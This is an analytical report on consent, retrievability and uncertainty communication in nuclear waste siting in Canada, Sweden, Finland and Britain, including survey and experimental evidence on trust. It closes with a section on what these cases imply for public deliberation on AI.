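The calculation leaves out the danger of the open tunnels, which could flood or be left unguarded in a war. Some CoRWM members had objected to leaving later generations with that burden. Delaying a decision by adding a step also helps only if people can learn something before they take the step and can then decline to take it. Monitoring is meant to help them learn. The power to decline comes from retrievability, the ability to take waste back out after it has gone underground, and from a right of withdrawal, which lets a host community leave the siting process before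 a stated point.

### Adaptive phased management

NWMO set out the plan in *Choosing a Way Forward*, a draft it published in 2005 before its final recommendation. None of the three options it had studied met every aim citizens had named. Deep disposal was the strongest over very long periods but left later generations little say. NWMO therefore proposed a fourth option, with an illustrative timeline.

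| Years | Work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 (phase 1) | Find a willing community with suitable rock; assess the environmental effects | Whether to build a shallow underground store at the site and move fuel there early |
| 30–60 (phase 2) | Test the rock and the technology in an underground laboratory | When to build the deep repository |
| 60–90 (phase 3) | Place the fuel in the repository and start monitoring it | Whether the regulator should license operation |
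| 90–300 (phase 3) | Monitor the full repository | When to close it, and whether to monitor it afterwards |

NWMO wrote that society would judge before each step whether it was certain enough to go on. But after the government adopts the plan, the timeline includes only two decisions, apart from licensing, about whether to do something. One concerns the shallow store, which NWMO later dropped from its plans, and the other concerns monitoring after closure. For building and closing the repository, the only decision is when. If people never became confident enough, the fuel would stay where it was by default, as the timeline does not include an option to choose another method.

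The plan's funding supports the promise of choice better. NWMO wanted the waste owners to pay for the plan, based on cautious cost estimates, so that a later generation would not have to pick the cheapest option because the money had run out.

Three centuries of monitoring would reveal some mistakes but not others. At the rate of sulphide corrosion SKB expects while the clay is intact, a canister would lose about 0.0002 mm of copper in 300 years, which instruments beside it could hardly confirm. But monitoring would have a good chance of detecting the early failures that Szakálos and Leygraf predicted for Sweden. Keeping the repository open could therefore refute the worst predictions of early failure, but 300 years without detected problems would provide little evidence about the canisters' condition after 100,000 years. Engineers also have a reason to limit the number of instruments, because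 a cable through the clay can become a path for water.

### Why people wanted the fuel to be retrievable

In June and July 2005, NWMO discussed the draft with 169 people in six cities. It invited people who had taken part in its earlier work or shown an interest in it, so their broad approval is weak evidence of public opinion, but their reasons are more useful. NWMO's *Dialogue on Choosing a Way Forward* (2005), a summary by the consultancy Stratos, reports nearly universal support for monitoring and majority support for retrievability. Supporters of retrievability wanted to be able to reach the fuel if monitoring found a problem, to use it for energy, or to treat it with better technology.

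These reasons call for different repositories. Someone who wants to deal with a leak needs access for as long as monitors can detect one, but can accept slow, expensive access. Someone who sees the fuel as an energy reserve wants cheap access, so burying it under several hundred metres of rock suits them poorly. Someone waiting for a better treatment can't know how long the wait will be. Those who opposed retrievability objected to its cost, the security risk, or the reprocessing that any reuse would involve.

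Access also gets harder in stages. Workers could move casks out of a shallow cavern much as they had moved them in. Once a container is packed in clay in a deep room, they have to remove the clay with remote equipment because of the radiation. If they have filled the tunnels, they must dig them out again, and after closure they need new shafts. In 2011 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, set out stages like these on a scale that shows retrieval becoming harder and more expensive. A developer can call the waste retrievable at almost any point on such a scale. Participants who are asked only whether they want retrievability will probably agree to it, but their answer will decide very little unless they also say how long the waste should stay retrievable and at what cost.

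The new plan and ordinary deep disposal both end with the fuel deep underground, and a few participants saw no material difference between them. But the plans differ in the centuries before closure, when the new plan expects a future society to choose the closure date.

That period now looks shorter. The project under federal review would last about 160 years. Construction would take about ten years, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet, and transport would take 50, according to the local news site Wawa-news. That leaves at most a century for preparing the site, monitoring the full repository and closing it, compared with 210 years between filling and closure in the 2005 timeline. Both schedules are provisional, and later generations could keep the tunnels open for longer. Still, anyone who supported the plan because of its long open period has reason to ask why that period now looks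 at least a century shorter.

Some participants in 2005 wanted a faster schedule, and many supported deciding in stages only if the process would finish. Participants also asked how NWMO would draw the boundaries of a "willing host community" and how it would measure willingness. Both questions came up again at almost every site where a community could refuse.

### Storuman and Malå vote no

In 1992 SKB wrote to every municipality in Sweden asking whether any would consider a feasibility study. Storuman and Malå, two sparsely populated municipalities in the north with no nuclear industry, agreed. The studies relied mainly on existing information and involved no deep drilling, so either side could withdraw without losing much. In September 1995, about 71 per cent of voters in Storuman rejected any further investigation. Malå voted two years later, with 54 per cent against and 44 per cent in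 favour. Both referendums were advisory, but SKB accepted the results and left both municipalities.

SKB then concentrated on municipalities with nuclear facilities or near one. Nyköping and Tierp declined drilling, while Oskarshamn and Östhammar accepted it. The right to refuse had made the search possible in a country where protesters had blocked test drilling in the 1980s, but it also steered the search towards places that already depended on the industry. This kind of search finds good enough rock in a place that agrees, and may leave the best rock in the country unexamined. Geology still mattered at the last step, when SKB chose the Östhammar site over the one in Oskarshamn in 2009, largely because its rock was drier.

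Shortly before that choice, SKB and its owners had agreed to contribute up to about 2 billion kronor to development in the two municipalities, and three quarters of the value would go to the one that did not get the repository. The split was clever because neither council could increase its municipality's share by playing down its doubts about safety.

### West Cumbria, January 2013

Britain adopted a voluntary process in 2008, after CoRWM advised the government to seek willing communities. Two borough councils in west Cumbria, Copeland and Allerdale, expressed an interest, as did Cumbria County Council. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the three councils agreed beforehand that going further would need consent at both borough and county level. A partnership of local organisations then spent about three years examining what taking part would involve.

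Geologists disagreed in public about whether the area was worth investigating. The British Geological Survey had screened it in 2010 and ruled out only the parts that were clearly unsuitable, such as those with coal or important groundwater. David Smythe, an emeritus professor of geophysics at the University of Glasgow, argued that the rest was unsuitable too. He thought the rock was too complex and faulted to predict, and that the high fells near the coast would drive groundwater through it and up towards the surface. He also thought the inquiry of the 1990s had already settled the matter. The partnership's geological adviser replied that nobody had studied most of the area closely enough to rule it out.

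The two sides were partly answering different questions. Smythe asked whether west Cumbria was a sensible place to look when other parts of England had simpler geology, while the government asked only whether the area might contain a suitable site. A councillor who could not judge groundwater flow could still see that the process never compared Cumbria with anywhere else.

In a 2012 telephone survey, 68 per cent of respondents in Copeland, 51 per cent in Allerdale and 50 per cent in the rest of the county supported moving to the next stage. On 30 January 2013, Copeland's executive voted 6 to 1 to continue, and Allerdale's voted 5 to 2 to continue. The county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against, and the process ended.

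Eddie Martin, the county council's leader, gave several reasons. He said doubt about the geology was reason enough to end the worry the process was causing, and that the government should look for the safest place for the waste, not the easiest. The government had still not put the right of withdrawal into law, although it had said it would. He also cited possible damage to the Lake District's reputation, and wanted better surface storage at Sellafield.

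The first two of these reasons are closely connected. If the suitability of the rock is in doubt, the best argument for continuing is that more studies would show whether the doubts are justified. The next stage consisted of desk studies, with no deep drilling, so it was easy to reverse. But a council will feel safe learning more only if it believes it can withdraw afterwards, and Cumbria had only a promise from ministers. A cheap, reversible step therefore looked like a commitment. The government could have passed the law first with little difficulty, though nobody can know whether that would have changed three or four votes in the council's cabinet.

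The refusal also left the geological question open. At workshops later that year, people who had followed the process complained that they still did not know whether west Cumbria was a reasonable prospect.

### The British search after Cumbria

In November and December 2013, the energy department held eleven workshops on a revised process. It recruited 68 members of the public in four places, and they met on two Saturdays with experts present. The participants wanted opponents of a repository to be heard as well as supporters. They repeatedly stressed the importance of "local people", but found it hard to say who these were.

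Participants from councils and other organisations distrusted some of the proposals, especially those on who would decide. They had reason to, because the government had proposed leaving the decision to district councils, which would have removed the veto that Cumbria County Council had just used. The government dropped that idea in 2014 but ruled that no single level of local government could stop the others from taking part.

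Under England's current policy, set in 2018, a community can withdraw at any time until it holds a test of public support. This right still rests on government policy, not an act of parliament. Participating communities receive up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to up to £2.5 million once deep drilling begins.

Several areas have since left the search. Nuclear Waste Services, the developer, dropped Allerdale in 2023 because it found too little suitable rock there. The council in the East Riding of Yorkshire pulled out in early 2024, only weeks after the talks became public. In Lincolnshire, the developer moved its proposed surface site from a disused gas terminal to farmland, and the district and county councils withdrew in 2025. Only Mid Copeland and South Copeland remain, both in the part of Cumbria where the boroughs voted to continue in 2013.

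The exits were quick and easy, which shows that withdrawal works in practice even without a statute. But they have also left Britain with no site and two neighbouring candidates, twenty years after CoRWM's report. If the geology there proves unsuitable, or residents vote no, the developer will have to start again.

### A refusal on Lake Huron

A Canadian company kept a similar promise in 2020. Ontario Power Generation, the province's electricity company, had wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste beside its Bruce nuclear station on Lake Huron, in a project separate from NWMO's. In 2013 it promised not to build without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site. A federal review panel found in 2015 that the project was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm. But in January 2020 the Nation's members voted 1,058 to 170 against the repository,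 and the company gave it up.

By then the company had spent well over a decade on the project and had come through the federal review. It kept its word even though stopping was expensive, and this is stronger evidence of a real right to refuse than an early exit like Storuman's.

### What Ignace and Wabigoon Lake agreed to

NWMO began looking for a site for spent fuel in 2010. Twenty-two communities volunteered to learn more, and by 2020 two areas remained: South Bruce, near the Bruce station, and the land between Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation in north-western Ontario. In each area, NWMO wanted agreement from both a municipality and an Indigenous nation.

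Ignace polled its residents in April 2024. Of 1,035 eligible voters, 660 took part and nearly 78 per cent of them were in favour, according to Food Industry Network's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation votes to move forward*. That is about 510 people, or half of those eligible. The township council voted unanimously in July to proceed. In South Bruce's October referendum, 51.2 per cent voted yes, a margin of 78 votes (CKNX News Today, 2024). South Bruce also needed the consent of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which had not set a date for its decision by November.

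Both municipalities had already negotiated payments. Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people, would receive about 170 million Canadian dollars over some 80 years, or around 2 million a year. South Bruce was offered 418 million over 138 years. No comparable figure for Wabigoon Lake appears to be public. Payments can be fair compensation for a burden that a small community accepts for the whole country, but they make the votes harder to interpret. A town that has lost much of its industry may vote yes because it is confident that the rock will contain the waste or because it has no other offers.

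Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation completed its own vote on 16 November 2024. The question was whether to "progress into a site characterization process" (Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, 2024), which means detailed study of the rock and its surroundings. The Nation was agreeing to find out whether the site was safe and suitable, and it said the yes vote "does not signify approval of the project" (quoted in Sarnia News Today, 2024). Its chief and council expected the studies and permits to take perhaps a decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process*.

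This is a precise form of consent to one step, but accounts of it soon became less precise. NWMO (2024) announced the same day that the community supported moving to the next phase "to host" a repository. Ten days later, NWMO named Wabigoon Lake and Ignace as the host communities. *Canada lands on spent fuel repository site*, published by the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, quotes NWMO's president crediting a "consent-based siting process" and says the Nation had indicated its willingness to host. A reader of only these later accounts would think the Nation had accepted the repository.

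The Nation could have made its terms easier to check. Its chief, Clayton Wetelainen, told NWOnewswatch that the vote gave "an overwhelming mandate" to continue to the next phase. *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation Votes to Continue in Study*, a newsletter from We the Nuclear Free North, a coalition that opposes the project, reports that the Nation did not disclose the percentage or the wording of the question. An Indigenous nation may have good reasons to keep an internal vote private, but outsiders then cannot check the size of the majority.

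The Nation has its own decision to make later. According to ReNew Canada's *NWMO submits Initial Project Description for Canada’s deep geological repository*, the Nation is running a Regulatory Assessment and Approval Process based on Anishinaabe law, through which it claims authority to review and decide on development in its territory.

Other communities had no vote. The coalition We the Nuclear Free North recalls in *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026) that the chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, which represents First Nations across the region, unanimously opposed the project in October 2024. Towns along the transport routes could not refuse either, although lorries or trains would carry the fuel past them for about 50 years. Participants had asked in 2005 how far the right to refuse should extend, and NWMO answered narrowly.

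### Thirty days for 1,233 pages

The federal review opened on 5 January 2026. The public had until 4 February to comment on NWMO's initial project description, which was 1,233 pages long, according to Wawa-news. Reading all of it in time would have meant reading 41 pages a day. Opponents complained about the deadline and about NWMO leaving long-distance transport out of the project.

The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada asked for comments only on a 92-page summary and offered funding to participants. That makes the task manageable, but readers have to consult the full document to judge whether the summary is fair. On 16 February, twelve days after the deadline, the agency published a summary of the issues people had raised, according to Arts Incubator's *Federal Regulators Outline Key Concerns for Revell Deep Geological Repository*.

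More opportunities followed. In March the agency referred the project to an independent review panel. In April it published draft guidelines for NWMO's impact statement, with another 30-day comment period and information sessions in Thunder Bay, Dryden, Ignace and nearby Melgund Township. The formal assessment began on 3 July, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of commencement of an impact assessment* (2026). A short first deadline matters less when people have several later chances to comment, provided that those comments can still affect the result.

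### From "whether" to "how"

By July that was no longer certain, because on 24 June ministers had proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act, a law meant to speed up large projects. Listing would give confidence that the main federal permits would be granted and move the question from "whether" the project should proceed to "how", according to the Minister of One Canadian Economy's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026). For two northern road projects in the same announcement, ministers made this depend on completing assessments under modern treaties, but they attached no such condition to the repository.

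Ministers also stated that listing would not affect safety decisions under nuclear law. *Feds publish notice to list nuclear waste project under Building Canada Act* (Rinne, 2026) reported that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission would still issue the licences. A stop on safety grounds would therefore remain possible in law. Brennain Lloyd of Northwatch, an environmental group in the coalition, has little faith in that safeguard because she says the commission has never refused a licence to a nuclear project. The lack of refusals she describes is relevant but incomplete evidence, since a regulator can also require years of further work from an applicant, as STUK did in Finland.

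Lloyd also objected, in an interview for *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* (Law, 2026), that Canada would lose any assessment of long-term safety because the official notice describes a 160-year project. That goes too far, because the commission's guidance requires applicants to assess the period of greatest impact, however distant. But she has identified a real gap in who would examine long-term safety. If the broader assessment shrinks, the very long term will be left to the licensing review of a technical safety case, where lay participants have the least to contribute.

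A second change, Bill C-39, is before parliament. It would make the commission the federal assessor of nuclear projects, replacing the joint review panels used now. The commission would have up to 300 days to report, followed by up to 65 days for a decision, and extensions would be possible. The bill was not yet law in mid-October, and its effect on a review already under way would depend on its transitional rules, according to NetNewsLedger's *Bill C-39 Fact Check* (2026).

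The commission's role matters for consent too. In a case about a different site, for low-level waste at Chalk River, the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the commission did not have to apply the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples when judging whether the government had consulted properly. The ruling covers the declaration's articles on free, prior and informed consent, as the law firm Torys explains in *Kebaowek* (2026). The government's ordinary duty to consult still applies, and the Supreme Court is due to hear a related case in 2027.

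The government had not decided on the listing by early November. *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation* (2026), a notice from Melgund Recreation, a community group near the site, reports that the government extended the comment deadline from 26 October to 15 January 2027. Opponents claim it did so because more than 1,000 comments had arrived, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Full vetting on waste plan urged*.

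Wabigoon Lake's members voted to let the studies begin, and their leaders told them approval was a separate matter. If ministers list the project first, they will have promised the main federal permits years before anyone has the results the Nation said it needed to decide. The Nation could still refuse at the end of its own process, but it would then be refusing a project the federal government had already declared to be in the national interest, which is much harder for a small community than declining a study.

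## Does admitting uncertainty raise or lower trust?

Wabigoon Lake's members agreed in 2024 to let studies begin, without approving a repository. Opinion surveys often don't separate such positions clearly. A resident can understand that copper might corrode, trust the developer and accept geological disposal as a national plan, yet still refuse to have a repository nearby. Admitting uncertainty could have different effects on understanding, trust, support for the national plan and willingness to live near a repository. Specialists often fear that admitting uncertainty damages trust. Dehmer (2021), in a talk for the German developer BGE, described researchers carefully setting out a range of uncertainties and listeners concluding that the researchers have no idea.

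### Doubting the safety, accepting the plan

People can have opinions about a repository without knowing much about it. *Survey on Swedish Citizens Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Repository* (2019) reports that 55 per cent of Swedes knew about plans for one, based on telephone interviews in December 2018 and January 2019. Most did not know where SKB wanted to build it, although surprisingly many knew about the copper canisters.

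Many people also accept disposal while doubting that it is safe. *Community Divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen 2010) reports that in a 2008 European Union survey, about 80 per cent of Finns agreed that there was no safe way of getting rid of high-level waste, and 65 per cent agreed that deep disposal was the most appropriate long-term solution. At least about 45 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements, so a headline based on only one of them would be misleading.

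### Polls in Östhammar and Oskarshamn

SKB has commissioned polls in its two Swedish municipalities since at least 2006.

| Poll | In favour, Östhammar | In favour, Oskarshamn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 73% | 79% | World Nuclear News |
| Between 2006 and the 2009 site choice | 77% | 83% | World Nuclear News |
| Spring 2018 | About 75% | 79% | SKB |
| 2020 | 82% | 80% | SKB |
| Spring 2024 | About 80% | About 80% | SKB |

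World Nuclear News' *Strong support for Swedish fuel repository* reports the first two polls, which asked people in both municipalities about hosting the repository. The later Oskarshamn figures refer to the encapsulation plant. Support across the two municipalities peaked at 86 per cent in 2023, according to SKB's *Record level of support for final repository* (2023).

The 2018 poll is the most useful for judging how the copper dispute affected local support, because the research company Novus carried out its 800 telephone interviews a few months after the court's statement on the canister. About three quarters of Östhammar's residents still favoured the repository, with a margin of error of at most 3.5 percentage points, according to SKB's *Large majority in favour of a nuclear fuel repository in Forsmark* (2018). In 2020 SKB reported 82 per cent support, the highest figure up to then,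 so the council's large majority that October was in line with the polling.

The open dispute clearly did not destroy local support. But asking people if they favour SKB's plans cannot show whether they had weighed the court's doubts, dismissed them or never heard of them. In 2024 Novus also asked about confidence in the company, this time interviewing 800 people in each municipality. According to SKB (2024), 8 out of 10 people in Östhammar and 9 out of 10 in Oskarshamn had high confidence in it. In both places, 9 out of 10 expected SKB to have a positive effect on the municipality, so some people in Östhammar expected benefits from SKB without having high confidence in it.

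The evidence from Canada and Britain is weaker on this point. The polls and votes in west Cumbria, Ignace and South Bruce each recorded opinion at a single moment, so they cannot show how people reacted to learning about a particular uncertainty.

### Eurajoki before and after the digging began

Finland has a longer series of surveys, in which the energy industry asked people every year whether final disposal in the Finnish bedrock was safe. Until 2011, the surveys included a separate sample from Eurajoki.

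| Year | Eurajoki: safe | Eurajoki: not safe | Finland: safe | Finland: not safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 17% | 60% | 14% | 59% |
| 1993 | 39% | 39% | 21% | 46% |
| 1997 | 54% | 34% | 30% | 45% |
| 2000 | 45% | 41% | 26% | 54% |
| 2003 | 53% | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| 2004 | 41% | 43% | 29% | 47% |
| 2008 | 41% | 34% | 31% | 44% |

In 2011, the last year with a local sample, 46 per cent of Eurajoki's residents considered disposal safe and 34 per cent did not (Kari et al., 2020, *First of its Kind*).

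Eurajoki residents' confidence fell by nine points between 1997 and 2000, a period that included the environmental assessment, when they had their best opportunity to question Posiva. National confidence fell by less. The sharpest change came between 2003 and 2004, when the share of Eurajoki residents who doubted the safety of disposal rose by 20 points, compared with 3 points nationally. In 2004 Posiva started excavating its underground research facility at Olkiluoto. The digging may have made a distant plan feel real to people nearby. If so, confidence can fall sharply without any new admission of uncertainty.

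In June 2008, the university researchers Kari and colleagues sent questionnaires to 3,000 people in Eurajoki and neighbouring municipalities, and 606 replied. In Eurajoki, 32 per cent considered disposal safe and 42 per cent did not, whereas the industry's survey that year found more residents who considered it safe than did not. Because only 20 per cent of recipients replied, worried residents may be overrepresented in the university survey. Neither survey alone reliably shows how many residents considered disposal safe, but the industry's series is still useful for following changes.

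In the university survey, only 32 per cent of residents considered disposal safe, and some 57 per cent saw a substantial threat to the health of future generations. Yet 42 per cent agreed that the two existing nuclear companies should dispose of their waste at Olkiluoto, so at least one resident in ten accepted the repository without agreeing that it was safe.

Trust also depended on the question. Forty-four per cent of respondents rated STUK a reliable source of information, and 37 per cent rated Posiva reliable. But on the risk assessment, 39 per cent trusted Posiva and 32 per cent trusted the authorities. Other surveys found far higher trust in STUK as a source of information, so a figure for "trust in the regulator" means little without the question's wording.

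### Two small experiments on nuclear subjects

Residents hear many messages at once, so surveys cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Experiments can do this by giving different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups, but few have dealt with nuclear waste. *Communicating scientific uncertainties* (Seidl and Mintzlaff, 2023) describes an online survey in which 177 people saw results from German repository research, with the uncertainty presented in words, in numbers or in a graph. Participants rated their trust in the scientific validity of the information from 0 to 100.

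Men's and women's average ratings ranged from 47 to 61 across the three formats. In a second experiment, the researchers attributed a table of calculated doses to different organisations. Trust averaged 48.6 for a private disposal office, 48.1 for a university and 51.0 for a government agency. People's existing views on building a repository in Germany explained their trust better than anything else the researchers measured, although these views did not help to predict trust in the verbal version.

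This experiment compared ways of expressing uncertainty, and every group saw some uncertainty, so it cannot show whether admitting it lowers trust. The experiment was also small. If its three groups were equal, each had 59 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) or more. A Belgian experiment, *The impact of uncertainty communication on emotional arousal*, examined uncertainty about dismantling nuclear facilities, but its 134 participants worked for nuclear institutions and are a poor proxy for lay people.

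### Ranges, vague warnings and disagreement

Larger experiments on other subjects can measure smaller effects. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure. Others also saw a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

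The researchers then combined results from all four experiments. The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with readers who saw no uncertainty.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A fall of 0.21 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of readers who saw no uncertainty trusted the source more than the average reader of the verbal statement did. For the numerical range, the share is about 51 per cent, practically the same as the 50 per cent that would mean no difference. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range on the BBC News website, where they surveyed 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some read that the rate was 3.9 per cent, others that it was between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent.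 The range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Readers of the verbal statement lost some trust in the number, which is reasonable if they had thought it was exact. The statement was also vaguer than the range because it didn't include how far off the number might be. A developer that can calculate a range should therefore publish it instead of writing that "some uncertainty remains".

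The experiments, however, concerned facts about the past and present that better measurement could settle, such as last year's unemployment. Specialists have no agreed range to publish for the hardest repository questions, such as how future governments will behave. A developer therefore has to describe this deeper uncertainty mainly in words, the format that reduced trust more in the experiments. It can still be specific by naming the assumption in doubt and explaining what would happen if it were wrong.

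Van der Bles and colleagues did not test disagreement among specialists. People may react worse to it than to an error range, because a dispute gives them reason to suspect that one side is incompetent or biased, while a range looks like the product of careful measurement. The copper controversy was such a dispute, so experiments with error ranges may understate how much it could have reduced trust. If trust did fall, Östhammar's steady polls show that the loss did not turn into local opposition.

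People's existing opinions also affect their trust. In the fourth experiment, about migration to Britain, participants who disliked immigration trusted the statistics less, but uncertainty affected their trust no more than other people's. This fits the German finding that people's view of a repository strongly influences their trust in information about it. Better wording alone is unlikely to win over someone who already opposes a repository, and admitting uncertainty may not reduce its supporters' trust much.

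Balanced wording need not reduce trust either. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* describes two British experiments in which people read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that disclosed uncertainty. The balanced message did not undermine trust in the evidence. A developer that judges its brochures only by support for the project would not learn whether people trust the brochures.

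### When the evidence changes

Some of what a developer tells residents today will probably turn out to be wrong before a repository closes. An experiment that measures trust straight after a single message cannot show how trust changes when that happens. Charlotte Dries and her colleagues gave 800 people online different versions of an invented statement from a public health authority. Dries concluded that explaining uncertainty did not erode trust and helped maintain it when the evidence changed, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

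In December 2020, as the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived, Stedtnitz ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 British adults to estimate the immediate drawbacks and later benefits of reporting uncertainty. A trial registered in June 2025, *Understanding Uncertainty* (Mcmahon, 2025), may add evidence on whether forecasters who state their uncertainty keep more credibility when the forecast is wrong, but the registration contains only the plan.

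Dries's result suggests that overconfidence can damage trust in a way that opinion polls would not reveal until something went wrong. SKB's announcement that disposal was "now fully investigated" could look harmless in every yearly poll and still damage trust later. But a health authority may correct its advice within weeks, while a waste company may not have to correct a claim about copper for decades. By then, different people will run the company and live in the municipality. Nobody has tested whether the benefit of honesty lasts that long.

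### Jobs, money, volunteers and regulators

Communication is only one possible reason a community accepts a repository, and the 2008 Eurajoki survey allows a rough comparison with others. The table shows how strongly residents' views correlated with their willingness to let Posiva expand the repository for its owners' waste. Kendall's tau runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

| View | Correlation with acceptance |
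|---|---|
| Disposal in the Finnish bedrock is safe | 0.66 |
| Olkiluoto should get another reactor | 0.64 |
| The repository makes the area a better place to live | 0.59 |
| Posiva is trustworthy on the risk assessment | 0.58 |
| A municipality that accepted reactors has a duty to take the waste | 0.50 |
| The authorities are trustworthy on the risk assessment | 0.33 |
| The repository helps the local economy | 0.30 |
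| The repository creates jobs | 0.27 |

Expecting jobs correlated least with support for the repository. About two thirds of residents expected it to bring jobs, including many who opposed it, so this expectation did not distinguish supporters from opponents very well. Jobs could still help explain why Eurajoki accepted a repository when places without a nuclear industry refused. The correlations also don't show what causes what, since people may conclude that the project is safe because they like it, as well as the other way round.

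Money is a more plausible explanation for the council's change of position. In 1980 Eurajoki demanded and received a written assurance that the power company would not dispose of its spent fuel there, and the council restated its opposition as late as 1993. It adopted a neutral position in 1994 and signed a cooperation agreement with the company in 1995, around the time of a tax reform that greatly affected the municipality's income. Yet Kari points out that the council also supported later expansions of the repository, when its finances depended less on the industry. Many residents had also become more confident before the reform.

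Self-selection makes successful communication look more effective than it is. Webler, Tuler and Rosa (2011) write in *Options for Developing Public and Stakeholder Engagement* that the prospect of jobs, payments and tax revenue encourages communities to volunteer. Places that expect little benefit or dislike nuclear power don't volunteer, so they are left out of the comparison. Finland's candidates were not a neutral sample either, though not all of them volunteered. In 1985 the power company Teollisuuden Voima listed 102 possible locations. It chose 101 through geological screening and added Eurajoki separately, partly because the fuel would not have to travel far.

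Trust in the national regulator, STUK, looks less important in the table than trust in the developer. But the question was about "the authorities" in general, and residents may rely on STUK without thinking much about it. STUK could also matter more to the council, whose chairman said he would follow STUK's judgment, than to individual residents.

Physical risk alone also makes it difficult to explain why acceptance in Eurajoki depended on whose waste it was. Of the residents, 42 per cent would accept a larger repository for waste from Posiva's owners, 20 per cent for waste from other Finnish companies, and 5 per cent for imported waste. The rock and the uncertainty about copper would be the same in each case, but residents probably did not feel the same responsibility for the waste. Kari concludes that neither economic dependence nor familiarity with the industry is enough to explain acceptance.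 The relationship with the developer and the expected effect on the community's well-being also mattered.

### Comparing Sweden with Finland

These cases can't show whether admitting uncertainty raises or lowers trust, because no country changed how it talked about uncertainty while keeping the jobs, payments, regulator and legal rights the same. Support was 80 per cent in Östhammar, Sweden, and 42 per cent in Eurajoki, Finland, but the Swedish figure comes from telephone interviews for SKB in 2024, and the Finnish one from a 2008 university questionnaire that most recipients did not answer. Sweden also funded critics, held court hearings and let Östhammar keep its veto for longer, so its openness may not explain the difference.

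The two cases still rule out some general claims. Östhammar's community kept supporting a repository through a public dispute about its safety, so a developer cannot justify secrecy by claiming that open disagreement always ends consent. Eurajoki's council consented without such a dispute, so consent does not prove that a developer has been open. Neither case shows how much a frank brochure would raise or lower trust.

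A developer could measure this with little extra effort by sending half the households in a municipality a brochure that names the main unresolved questions and the other half its usual brochure, then asking both groups about all four outcomes. Detecting a change in trust of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of verbal uncertainty on trust in sources, takes roughly 390 people per group. SKB's yearly poll already reaches 800 people in Östhammar. The developer would also need to survey the same people again after a new research result, because the benefit of a frank brochure may appear only then.

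## What carries over to public deliberation on AI

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the size of that gap a question "that society must answer", but does not explain how. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, points out that the proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. NWMO had a similar task in 2004, when it had to find out what Canadians valued before it recommended a method. But the techniques that helped in the nuclear waste cases relied on conditions that AI often does not meet.

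### What assemblies on AI have discussed

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals at a citizens' assembly on AI in 2025, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents. Participants thought AI might be developing "too rapidly for the pace of politics", the report says. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event in Edinburgh in spring 2026, where 99 people discussed skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Many came from government, the health service, finance or universities, so the event resembled CoRWM's stakeholder meetings more than its citizens' panels.

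Neither set of proposals focused on catastrophic risk, so these events are weak evidence of how lay people would handle expert disagreement about it. To judge that, an evaluator would need the briefing papers, the list of specialists, participants' questions, and a record of their opinions before and after the events.

Several proposals would give citizens' assemblies a more direct role in decisions about advanced AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of developers and national governments, to help set the pace of AI development. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes briefing 100 randomly selected Americans for three months and then having them choose "constitutions", documents that set out how AI models should behave. A government centre could call them back if capabilities changed.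 One of the five templates in Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* has citizens review AI summits and scientific reports.

The online essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging values and acceptable risk because these judgments don't normally require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. NWMO similarly separated values from technology, but participants' values turned out to depend partly on technical forecasts.

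### When specialists dispute the hazard itself

Both sides in the Swedish copper dispute agreed that spent fuel was dangerous, whereas AI specialists disagree about whether advanced systems could threaten humanity at all. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports a median risk estimate of 5 per cent from a 2023 survey of AI experts, 10 per cent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, another prominent computer scientist, thinks the danger is smaller than that from an asteroid.

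These estimates also describe different events. The survey's estimate is for extinction or permanent loss of power within 100 years if superintelligence arrives, Hinton's is for extinction within 30 years without strong regulation, and Amodei's is for anything that goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Putting them side by side in a chart would mislead a lay panel.

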